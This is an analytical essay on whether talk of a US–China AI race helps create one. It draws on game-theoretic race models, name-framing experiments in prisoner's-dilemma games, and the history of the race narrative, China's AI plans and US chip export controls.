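
### Talk about the prize

Claims that China is racing raise p, the probability a government assigns to its rival racing. Claims that the winner will dominate everyone else can matter more, because they raise the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. If that payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, a government will race once p passes 1/5 instead of 1/3. If it rises above 4, the government will race whatever it expects its rival to do, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. People who describe a race can therefore create the pressure to race that they think they are reporting, if they convince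 officials that the prize is decisive.

Transformer describes something like this in Washington. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the administration grew more worried about AGI, and the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in policy circles. Officials then settled on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. But ChatGPT itself might have raised officials' estimate of how much winning the race would be worth.

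If warnings about defeat lead officials to value losing at −7 rather than 0, they will race as soon as p passes 1/10. They would still hold back if they were certain the rival would too, so the game remains a stag hunt, but restraint now requires much more trust.

Talk of danger can also discourage a race. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, a philosophy teacher calculates how much danger it takes to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm if people lose control of AI, and q the chance that the winner loses control. Mutual restraint changes nothing, so it is worth 0. Building superintelligence alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than restraint once q exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities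 at least that high.

Katzke and Futerman also reject the prisoner's dilemma and call the contest a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. But these conclusions depend on what leaders value. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes AI will defeat ageing may put a very high value on winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay quotes, raised a more serious difficulty in 2024. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that economic and military predominance is at stake. Evidence that AI is powerful would then increase W as well as D, and might not bring anyone closer to restraint.

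### Jervis and Wendt

The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in a 1978 article on cooperation under the security dilemma. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual restraint, lose less when a rival exploits their restraint, gain less from exploiting the rival, or suffer more when both sides compete. Expecting the rival to cooperate also makes them more likely to do so. In the worked example, that expectation is p, and the other factors are payoffs.

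Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also stress how hard it can be to tell them apart. AI makes this problem acute because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or break into it. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for example by locating an enemy's submarines, which would weaken its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of a decisive lead could set off an arms race, so a state might start racing for a lead that turns out to be impossible.

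Jervis mostly took states' aims as given and asked how fear affects states. Alexander Wendt's 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* is about where those aims come from. Wendt argued that states learn whether a neighbour is a friend or an enemy from how they treat one another, because the lack of a world government doesn't settle the question. He noted that British missiles meant something different to Americans than Soviet missiles did. Two states that keep responding to each other's precautions with their own may learn to be enemies.

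Jervis's argument explains how p can rise while the payoffs stay the same. Wendt's implies that the payoffs also depend on the relationship between the states, since overtaking a friend is worth less than overtaking an enemy. But he admitted that if one state really is a predator, the others have to defend themselves or suffer for it. So even if his theory is right, we still need to find out what China wants.

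Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that theories of international relations can also be self-fulfilling. Leaders who think that only force counts adopt suspicious policies and provoke the hostility they expected. The members of the European Union believed in common rules, gave up some sovereignty, and got a more cooperative Europe. Their beliefs may have helped, but American soldiers were protecting many of these countries at the time, so it is hard to tell how much those beliefs would have achieved without that protection.

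### Knowing how close the rival is

Belief can also make a race more dangerous after it has started. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that several teams are already competing to build the first powerful AI, and calculate how much safety the teams will give up.

Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. In a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

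Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams are safest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster in that case. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, and 42 per cent if every team knows everyone's. With five teams, the risk is 60 per cent when no team knows anyone's skill, and about 67 per cent in the other two cases.

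When every team's skill is known, the leading team only has to stay ahead of the team in second place. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes less care when its rival is close. Suppose that, at full enmity (e = 1), a leader is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead. If it follows the same rule, the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent. Claims that China is only months behind could have this effect on an American company that was going to keep developing AI anyway.

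This finding is consistent with the history of the missile gap. Satellite photographs gave Americans a reason to relax because they revealed a long American lead, and in the model, too, a leader that discovers it has a long lead becomes more careful. Knowledge still increases the danger on average, because teams sometimes learn instead that the contest is close. The exception is when skill matters little and enmity is low. Teams are then safer if they know everyone's skill than if each knows only its own.

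Talk can plausibly change enmity. If officials believe that whoever wins AI wins everything, their enmity (e) will be close to 1. When two teams know each other's skill, halving e cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. But no team in the model can stay out of the race, so it doesn't show whether knowing a rival's intentions would prevent one. Abraham and colleagues criticise the model for leaving out the incentives that lead countries to invest.

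### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND try to specify those incentives. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The first country gets A, and the other gets B from adopting the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If both accelerate or neither does, their chances are equal. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control.

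The extra value a country expects from accelerating against a slower rival is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they are in what the RAND team calls a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, so that the extra value is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. If c is 3, mutual restraint gives each country 6, and a country that accelerates alone gets only 5. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets 1 by holding back and 3 by accelerating too, so it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below 1/3. If c is 10, it can hold back even if it thinks that chance is nearly 80 per cent.

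The title of the RAND report calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, but in the report's model that depends on how the countries judge the prize and the danger. The report treats these judgements as something governments could revise. The model also assumes that both countries make the same judgements. If Beijing instead thinks c is high and Washington thinks it is low, Washington accelerates no matter what it expects Beijing to do, and Beijing accelerates because it can see that Washington will. Convincing only one government of the danger may therefore fail to prevent a race.

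The treatment of c is also disputable. The model assumes that one country's haste creates all of the danger and that a second country's haste adds none. If a second racer adds to the danger, as seems likely, restraint is more attractive even after the rival has started. The RAND team lists this assumption among those that future work could change.

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary progress along the way, so their beliefs about timing matter. Suppose that c is 1 and each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Mutual restraint is stable if steady work earns each country enough more per round than it could earn by accelerating alone. The difference has to be only about 0.05 if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but 1 if the chance is 50 per cent. People who say that AGI is very close can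 therefore make cooperation harder without mentioning China. When c is larger than the extra value of accelerating, believing that AGI is close makes cooperation easier, because the danger is also closer.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable, and in this model repeated play also makes it worse. Cooperation becomes possible only once Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries. Root and the RAND team agree that shared danger can change the game, but we can't learn from a model whether officials see the danger that way.

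### What happens when experimenters rename a game

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people cooperate less when the same game has a more competitive name. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known experiment in 2004. In their first study, 48 male American college students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The game was called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to the review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). Fellow students had picked each player as either likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who did.

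The researchers repeated the study with 40 Israeli trainee pilots, using Hebrew versions of the names, and again found more cooperation under the communal name. The trainees also expected more cooperation from each other under that name. Their flying instructors, who predicted the results without playing, expected the name to make no difference.

This leaves open whether the name changed what players wanted or what they expected from each other. Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson, Sara Munkhammar and Johanna Mollerstrom tried to find out in a 2012 article. In their first experiment, 448 Swedish students each chose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 kronor, and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player earned 5.

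When students played against each other, 44.9 per cent cooperated if the game was called the "Community Game" and 26.4 per cent if it was called the "Stock Market Game". Other students played against a computer that chose on behalf of a passive partner and cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. Of these students, 28.7 per cent cooperated in the Community Game and 26.8 per cent in the Stock Market Game, so the name made almost no difference. The effect of the name also disappeared in a later experiment in which the players moved one after the other.

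The researchers conclude that the game's name affects choices by changing what players expect their partner to do. Judged by money alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But many people dislike taking advantage of someone who has cooperated, and this can turn it into a stag hunt. For a student who would feel 40 kronor worse off after exploiting a partner, the 80 kronor payoff from doing so is worth only 40. That student should cooperate if the chance of the partner defecting is below 40 per cent, and the name helps in judging that chance. A second player who has seen the first player's move has nothing to guess, but the name should still have influenced that player if it had made people more generous.

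The results with the computer are harder to explain. It cooperated just as often as a person, so a student who cared only about the chance of the partner's cooperation should have treated the two alike. Mollerstrom and the other researchers suggest that people are willing to cooperate with a partner who chooses to be kind, but not with one that has no choice. The researchers also didn't ask the students what they expected, so the evidence that beliefs mattered is indirect.

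Other experiments are much less consistent. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists eleven, and in three of them people cooperated less under the "Community" name. In its own experiment, with 188 participants in Zurich, people contributed more under that name when they played ten rounds, but not when they made only one decision. Preferences seemed to matter as well as beliefs, because generous people acted on their generosity more under "Community" than under "Wall Street". In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), the "Wall Street" name increased contributions, and the effect disappeared once the researchers took players' beliefs into account. A name can apparently change what people expect of each other, but not always in the direction experimenters intend.

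The 2019 survey experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gave Americans different messages about an arms race with China. The report concludes that people who want to communicate the dangers of such a race have to explain the policy trade-offs. The experiment is relevant to public support for cooperation, but it didn't test whether race talk raises p among officials.

Polls suggest that voters don't accept the race narrative's assumption that falling behind is the worst outcome, even if they accept that there is a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competition for dominance. Yet when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead.

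### Do economists make people selfish?

The management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton similarly argued in 2005 that economic theories which assume people are selfish can make them selfish. Managers who believe such a theory watch their employees closely and pay them only for results. The employees then learn to do only what earns money, and the managers feel vindicated.

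*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* describes an experiment by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames that seems to support them. Participants divided money between a private account and a public one that benefited the whole group, and economics students were much more likely to keep their money for themselves. But selfish people may be more likely to study economics, so these students might have kept their money even if they had never heard the theory.

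Teppo Felin objected to the general idea in a 2006 comment on MacKenzie's work. Foss quoted the comment with approval in *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006). Felin argued that theories take effect when people have good reasons to think they are true. People may act on a false theory for a while, but reality corrects them. He also found it suspiciously convenient to call a theory performative when the world comes to match it and counterperformative when the world doesn't. In 2009, Felin and Foss answered Ferraro and colleagues at length, arguing that reality limits which theories can make themselves true.

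Their objection works well for a prisoner's dilemma. If defection pays whatever others do, a theory that predicts defection succeeds because of the payoffs, and people who expected cooperation soon learn they were wrong. In a stag hunt, experience can confirm either belief, because governments that all expect the same thing, whether restraint or a race, will act in ways that bring it about. A belief that the rival is racing can't sustain itself if the rival would hold back regardless. But if the rival would race in response, checking the facts after both sides have started will not reveal that the original belief was unfounded.

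Felin's complaint about counterperformativity could also be made against critics of the race narrative. If Chinese spending rises after an American speech, they can call the speech self-fulfilling, and if spending falls, they can say the speech deterred China. Their theory is testable only if they specify in advance which response they expect. The two games help with this, because reassuring evidence about the rival should change a government's behaviour in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

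### From students to states

Students in these experiments play with an anonymous partner for a few minutes and have almost nothing to go on except the name of the game. American and Chinese officials have intelligence agencies and decades of experience with each other, so a single word should influence them much less. But they hear the word "race" thousands of times, from people with something to gain, and no experiment has reproduced that.

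The size of the stakes may affect cooperation less than one would expect. Economists studied an American television game show in which pairs of contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for prizes of $200 to more than $22,000. They found that the amount had no significant effect on whether people cooperated. But losing even $22,000 is not comparable to a threat to national survival.

The number of competitors makes a bigger difference. An AI race includes several companies and more than two governments, and each must consider whether any of the others will race. If a company has four rivals and thinks each has an independent 10 per cent chance of racing, the chance that at least one will race is about 34 per cent. In the worked example, that would be enough to make the company race if a single rival could overtake it. Talk may therefore start a race more easily among many competitors than between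 two. Experiments with names don't show this, and *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* notes that a game's name generally has a weaker effect in larger groups than between two players.

The Swedish students played a stag hunt because some of them felt bad about exploiting a partner. A government may not feel bad about exploiting a rival, and would then need another reason to prefer mutual restraint, such as fear of losing control of AI. The experiments show how beliefs can matter once people have that preference, but not whether the US or Chinese government has it.

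The result about players who moved in turn carries over best to governments. The name lost its effect when the second player could see what the first had done, and governments can often see part of what their rivals do. They can count large data centres, for example, but can't see the ideas or software inside them. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires ways for each country to check on the other, and the experiments suggest that such checks would also reduce the influence of race talk. Without them, officials are more like the students who had to choose at the same time, and must rely more on what people tell them about the other side.

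## Whether the United States and China were racing before they were said to be

American officials have had to judge China's intentions on AI largely from what other Americans told them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined Stephen Cave in warning against race talk in 2018, thinks much of what they heard was untrue. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter circulated in 2025 and published by Springer in 2026, he argues that the US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he doesn't find China trying to win this one. He also concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a race to superintelligence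 (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

If he is right, people believed in the race before it began, as a self-fulfilling prophecy requires. But whether the two countries were already racing depends on what they were supposed to be racing for. Katzke and Futerman point out that most American politicians want a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could likewise want the world's best AI industry, and an army that uses AI, without trying to build AGI before anyone else.

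### Who told the story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the narrative from 2017 to 2025. Liu, a journalist, based much of the Transformer article on that paper. Liu uses a historical method, comparing what executives, investors and officials said about China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings with the policies they asked for and the contracts and government posts that they or their associates received.

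On this account, American fears of losing an AI race began in July 2017, when China's State Council, or cabinet, published its Next Generation AI Development Plan. The consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen, together with a Washington think tank, sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the new contest to the space race. At a 2018 Senate hearing about a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

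In an interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, gives Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, a prominent part in the rise of the race narrative. Schmidt was already advising the Pentagon when he began warning in late 2017 that China was overtaking the United States. He then suggested a national commission on AI and security and became its chairman. In 2021 the commissioners called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Siegel doesn't think one or two people created the narrative, because a trade war was already starting and Americans were ready to see China as a rival.

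This history shows who spread the narrative and who benefited from it, though Liu grants that some of these people had legitimate concerns. It is less clear how much effect the narrative had. AI improved a great deal between 2021 and 2024, so the Pentagon would probably have asked for more money even if nobody had mentioned China.

Liu also discloses a conflict of interest. Liu names Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, as well as fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is *Transformer*'s main funder and also funds the journalism centre where Liu was a resident. Liu's willingness to criticise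 the funder counts in the article's favour. But Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits *Transformer*, so the paper and the article shouldn't count as two independent sources.

### How the goal changed

People who spoke of a race didn't always mean a race to AGI. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the China analyst Paul Triolo writes that American policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, and later about China in particular. They feared that China would gain some strategic advantage if it reached AGI first, so they wanted to help American companies get there while slowing China down.

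Several of President Trump's advisers rejected this picture. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had proved wrong. If AGI isn't close, there is less reason to keep chips from China, and winning can mean getting the rest of the world to use American chips, models and standards. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) dated the change to May 2025, when the United States acted against Huawei's AI chips worldwide and signed large chip deals in the Middle East.

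The companies disagreed along similar lines. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the limits misguided and said America wins by sharing its technology. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change in policy partly to American technology companies that had made as much money as they could from hardware controls and were looking for customers abroad.

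People have used the race with China to argue both for and against selling it chips. The narrative therefore can't have determined either policy, though it may have kept Americans from asking whether beating China should be the aim at all. Rendall and colleagues instead see the decision to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing either.

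### The 2024 commission and its evidence

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation to Congress. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence in the commission's report for his Obsolete article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that the United States build it and never in analyzing what China was doing. Lovely also found errors that suggest the commissioners had little technical help. They described OpenAI as a model rather than a company, and defined AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people and as systems better than the smartest people at everything.

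Lovely asks why such a long report left out the evidence that China was racing, if there was any, but doesn't claim that China wasn't. The commissioners may have relied on intelligence they couldn't publish, but they asked Congress for a wartime effort based on a claim that neither the public nor most researchers could check. Reuters printed Helberg's remark without questioning it. Helberg, who advised the chief executive of Palantir, later became an under secretary of state.

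Lovely compares the episode to the missile gap. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief lobbyist had warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap" with China. But a poorly supported claim can still be true, so whether the comparison holds depends on what China was actually doing.

### What China's plans were for

Under the 2017 plan, China was to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. According to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, the industry was then worth about 10 billion yuan, so it would have to grow a hundredfold. Lovely notes that even this would leave China behind the United States, which market forecasters expected to have a $224 billion AI industry by 2030. The target was large for an industrial policy, but far smaller than one would expect from a country that thought it would control a superintelligence.

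The plan's translators disagreed about how seriously to take it. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the legal scholar Rogier Creemers calls the plan "not a moonshot" and compares it to a list for Santa. The plan's drafters wanted to modernise the army, but also to reduce the cost of caring for an ageing population, improve city transport and make civil servants more accountable. They included some passages mainly to satisfy rival ministries. In the same collection, Triolo and Graham Webster think the Ministry of Science and Technology used the plan to regain some of its fading influence.

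Elsa Kania, who also worked on the translation, emphasised that China's leaders saw AI as central to international competition. She pointed to the detailed research agenda, the funding and the plans to share civilian advances with the army, and thought China might surpass the United States. Creemers didn't dismiss the plan either, and expected the government to spend a lot of money on it.

Siegel writes that provincial governments tend to respond to such plans by competing for central funding, presenting their own projects as contributions to the national goal. Much of the racing therefore takes place between Chinese provinces. Americans who didn't know this imagined a single strategy that Beijing would carry out exactly as written. Translation added to the confusion. Chinese has no articles, so a reader has to decide whether officials wanted China to be "a" leading centre of AI or "the"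 leading centre. Some American readers also took a phrase in a section on basic research to mean AGI, though it probably referred to general-purpose models.

*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) is the best early account of what Chinese officials thought. Gregory Allen, an American defence analyst, made four trips to China in 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and executives. He concluded that President Xi and other leaders considered AI critical to future economic and military power. He put government spending on AI in the tens of billions of dollars. Two regional governments alone had each promised 100 billion yuan, or nearly $15 billion. The defence ministry had just set up two AI and robotics centres with more than 100 researchers each. An executive at a large defence company told a conference that no people would fight on future battlefields.

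Allen found that China was already working hard on military AI in 2018, which suggests that the competition was not entirely an American invention. Yet many of the same officials told him they feared an arms race. In September 2018 a government think tank published a white paper urging Beijing to avoid one. Allen thought their fear could be sincere, because governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

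None of this was a race to AGI, and later plans don't look like one either. Liu reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, which the government hopes will strengthen the economy and help it cope with an ageing population. In the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, officials promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a term that in Chinese can also mean general-purpose AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers didn't think AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of anything like a Manhattan Project. Liu adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as it would need to do if it were seriously trying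 to build AGI.

Liu also compares investment in Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that wants to build AGI and has raised about $2 billion, with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. This comparison overstates the gap between the two countries' investment, because Zhipu is a start-up and China has much richer companies. Alibaba, for example, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Still, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Liu that Chinese developers were racing in other ways, by making AI cheaper to run, getting more people to use it and building it into machines.

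Outsiders have to infer most of this from public documents. The legal analysis *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China's internal debates on AI policy are closed to them, so the evidence is more circumstantial than for the United States. The Manhattan Project was secret, but a comparable AI project would be harder to hide because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. A smaller one might escape notice.

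It is also unclear whether China chose not to race or couldn't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever larger models when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Part of what looks like restraint may be the result of American chip controls, and China might race if it had the chips. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the AI+ Initiative fits the way the Communist Party thought about AI six years earlier, as a tool for economic and social goals. That was before the main chip controls, so China's approach may not be a result of them.

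### Signs of a Chinese race

The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI is stronger for companies than for the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the eventual goal. People cite similar statements as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing, so it would be inconsistent to ignore these. But they don't show that the Chinese state is directing the effort. Siegel heard, partly at second hand, that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 puzzled Chinese regulators, who wondered where the company had come from.

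The Chinese state has also become more interested in AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's leading committee, that AI was a strategic technology, that China must master high-end chips and basic software, and that it must prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges". Amadori and colleagues point to the state-owned Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics. They also cite reports that the authorities told leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. The travel advice suggests that Beijing regards its AI companies' knowledge as a national asset.

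Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that race talk is almost exclusively Western may also be too strong. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a sense in Beijing, as well as in Washington and company boardrooms, that technological competition is becoming zero-sum and that the winner will shape the rest of the century. Chinese leaders could believe this about technology in general without believing that the competition is for AGI.

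Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote in January 2026 that the gap narrows and widens, and that Chinese laboratories would be well placed to follow if an American one built superintelligence. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, and the strongest American models are only months ahead of them.

But a country can stay close behind without trying to overtake. In a comment that Lovely republished, the writer Gwern Branwen summarised what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard in China in 2024, which was that officials, researchers and investors there weren't interested in an AI arms race. They expected Americans to do the expensive exploring and thought China could catch up a few years later and sell the results more cheaply. This account is second-hand and out of date, but it shows how a country might end up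 a few months behind without a national plan to win.

An American company worried about its lead may not care about the difference, and may take fewer precautions whenever a rival gets close, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Proof that Beijing has no plan to build AGI would therefore calm some American fears but not others.

Rendall and colleagues write that the AI competition still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The newest evidence comes from China's commerce ministry, which on 16 October 2026 proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them over the internet, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.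 The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. These controls would be far looser than nuclear secrecy, but they suggest that Beijing now thinks it has technology worth keeping from others. They could equally be a bargaining move, since Washington had restricted exports of its own technology first.

The evidence up to 2024 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on AGI but not on AI as a whole. China was competing for industrial and military strength, but there is little sign that its government was trying to reach AGI first. Since 2025 it has become harder to say that no one in China is racing to AGI.

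### Did American reports prompt the 2017 plan?

If American race talk began as a response to China's 2017 plan, it can't have caused the plan. But earlier American actions might have. In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI and its importance to the economy and national security. In *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, Metz (2018) found the Chinese plan remarkably similar to them, and Kania told him that the American plans were "seemingly the impetus" for it. An earlier opinion article was titled *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017).

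Chinese officials certainly had the chance to read the reports. Allen found that Chinese government bodies routinely translated and circulated papers on AI by the American government and think tanks, and the plan refers to other countries' AI strategies.

But China's interest in AI predated the American reports. The Wilson Center (2017) lists a robotics industry plan that Chinese ministries issued in April 2016 and a three-year AI plan that followed in May, both months before the reports came out. The reports could therefore at most help explain why the cabinet took over AI planning from the ministries in 2017, and why its plan took the form it did.

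Another possible cause of that change is AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game, and in May 2017, two months before the plan came out, it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that these defeats had spurred Chinese politicians to act. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, and Quartz repeated the story, but both accounts depend on the same two unnamed professors.

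These possible causes were a company's demonstration of what AI could do and a government's published plans for it, not race talk. If Chinese officials responded to either, they were responding to a rival's ability or intentions, as believers in competitive compulsion would expect.

What happened next fits Merton's idea better, because each country seems to have misread the other's documents. Chinese officials had apparently taken the Obama reports as national strategy, but by early 2018 the Trump administration had done little with them, according to Metz, and a former Google policy specialist said that researchers were still waiting for direction from the White House. Americans made a similar mistake about China's plan. Metz reported that technologists saw it as a direct challenge and compared it to the Apollo 11 moon mission, six months after Creemers had explained why it wasn't one. Axios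 (2017) reported that China seemed to intend to spend "much, much more" on AI research than the United States, while admitting that comprehensive figures weren't available. These impressions could spread without anyone lying, as long as officials and journalists assumed that a foreign government would do everything it had written down.

### Did the chip controls speed up self-reliance?

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls are a harder test of the claim that talk of a race helps to cause one, because a Chinese company that can't buy a chip needs another supplier whether or not American officials talk about a race.

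China had wanted technological self-reliance for years. It was a goal of Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, and of the 2017 AI plan. In April 2018, the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts and nearly put it out of business. That October, Xi told the Politburo that China must keep critical AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". The 2022 controls therefore strengthened an existing aim, as earlier American measures probably had.

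US export controls may well have sped up Chinese chipmaking. Before 2022, one of the main obstacles for Chinese makers of AI chips was that Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's. The controls took away much of that choice and gave domestic chipmakers customers who would accept worse chips while the technology improved. *Phenomenal World* concludes that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. David Sacks, while working at the White House, said he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own.

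Siegel calls the question open. The controls could have made China both try harder and progress more slowly. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the parts of the chip industry that the controls covered with similar parts that they didn't, but China was subsidising both. Chinese laboratories still have fewer advanced chips than American laboratories do, so the controls have probably delayed Chinese AI even if they helped Chinese chipmakers.

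Race talk is partly responsible for the controls' effects on China only if it persuaded officials to adopt them. The alarm about AGI that followed ChatGPT can't explain the first controls, because the government issued them a month before ChatGPT came out, but earlier beliefs might. Liu cites a WIRED report that traces the work on the controls to several people who had been at CSET or in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford and worked with Schmidt's commission. But the government publicly justified the controls by citing China's military use of the chips, and an official could support them for that reason without believing in a race to AGI.

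The Trump administration came close to a natural experiment, because its officials talked about the race more loudly than their predecessors while relaxing some chip controls. If China had been reacting only to the controls, its drive for self-reliance should have eased. Siegel recalls a 2026 headline that Beijing would pursue self-reliance in AI at all costs, which suggests that the drive did not ease. But the talk need not be the reason, since a government that has lost its supply of chips once will expect to lose it again, particularly when the supplier changes policy every few years.

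American talk is therefore most likely to have influenced China's actions through policy. Some U.S. officials feared that China would win, that fear contributed to the chip controls, and the controls gave China another reason to build its own chips. There is much less evidence that China changed its plans directly because of anything Americans said, although Chinese officials were clearly listening.

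### The race among American companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that there is a race to AGI, but he thinks it is mainly between American companies. He and Loke add that these companies use the possibility of Chinese AGI to justify what they are doing.

The dates support him. Altman proposed in May 2015 that someone should develop advanced AI before Google did, two years before China's AI plan. OpenAI's founders knew that Google had the same goal as they did. Since then, the leading companies have competed for the same researchers, chips, investors and customers. This competition is much closer to a race in the usual sense than anything that happened between the American and Chinese governments before 2022.

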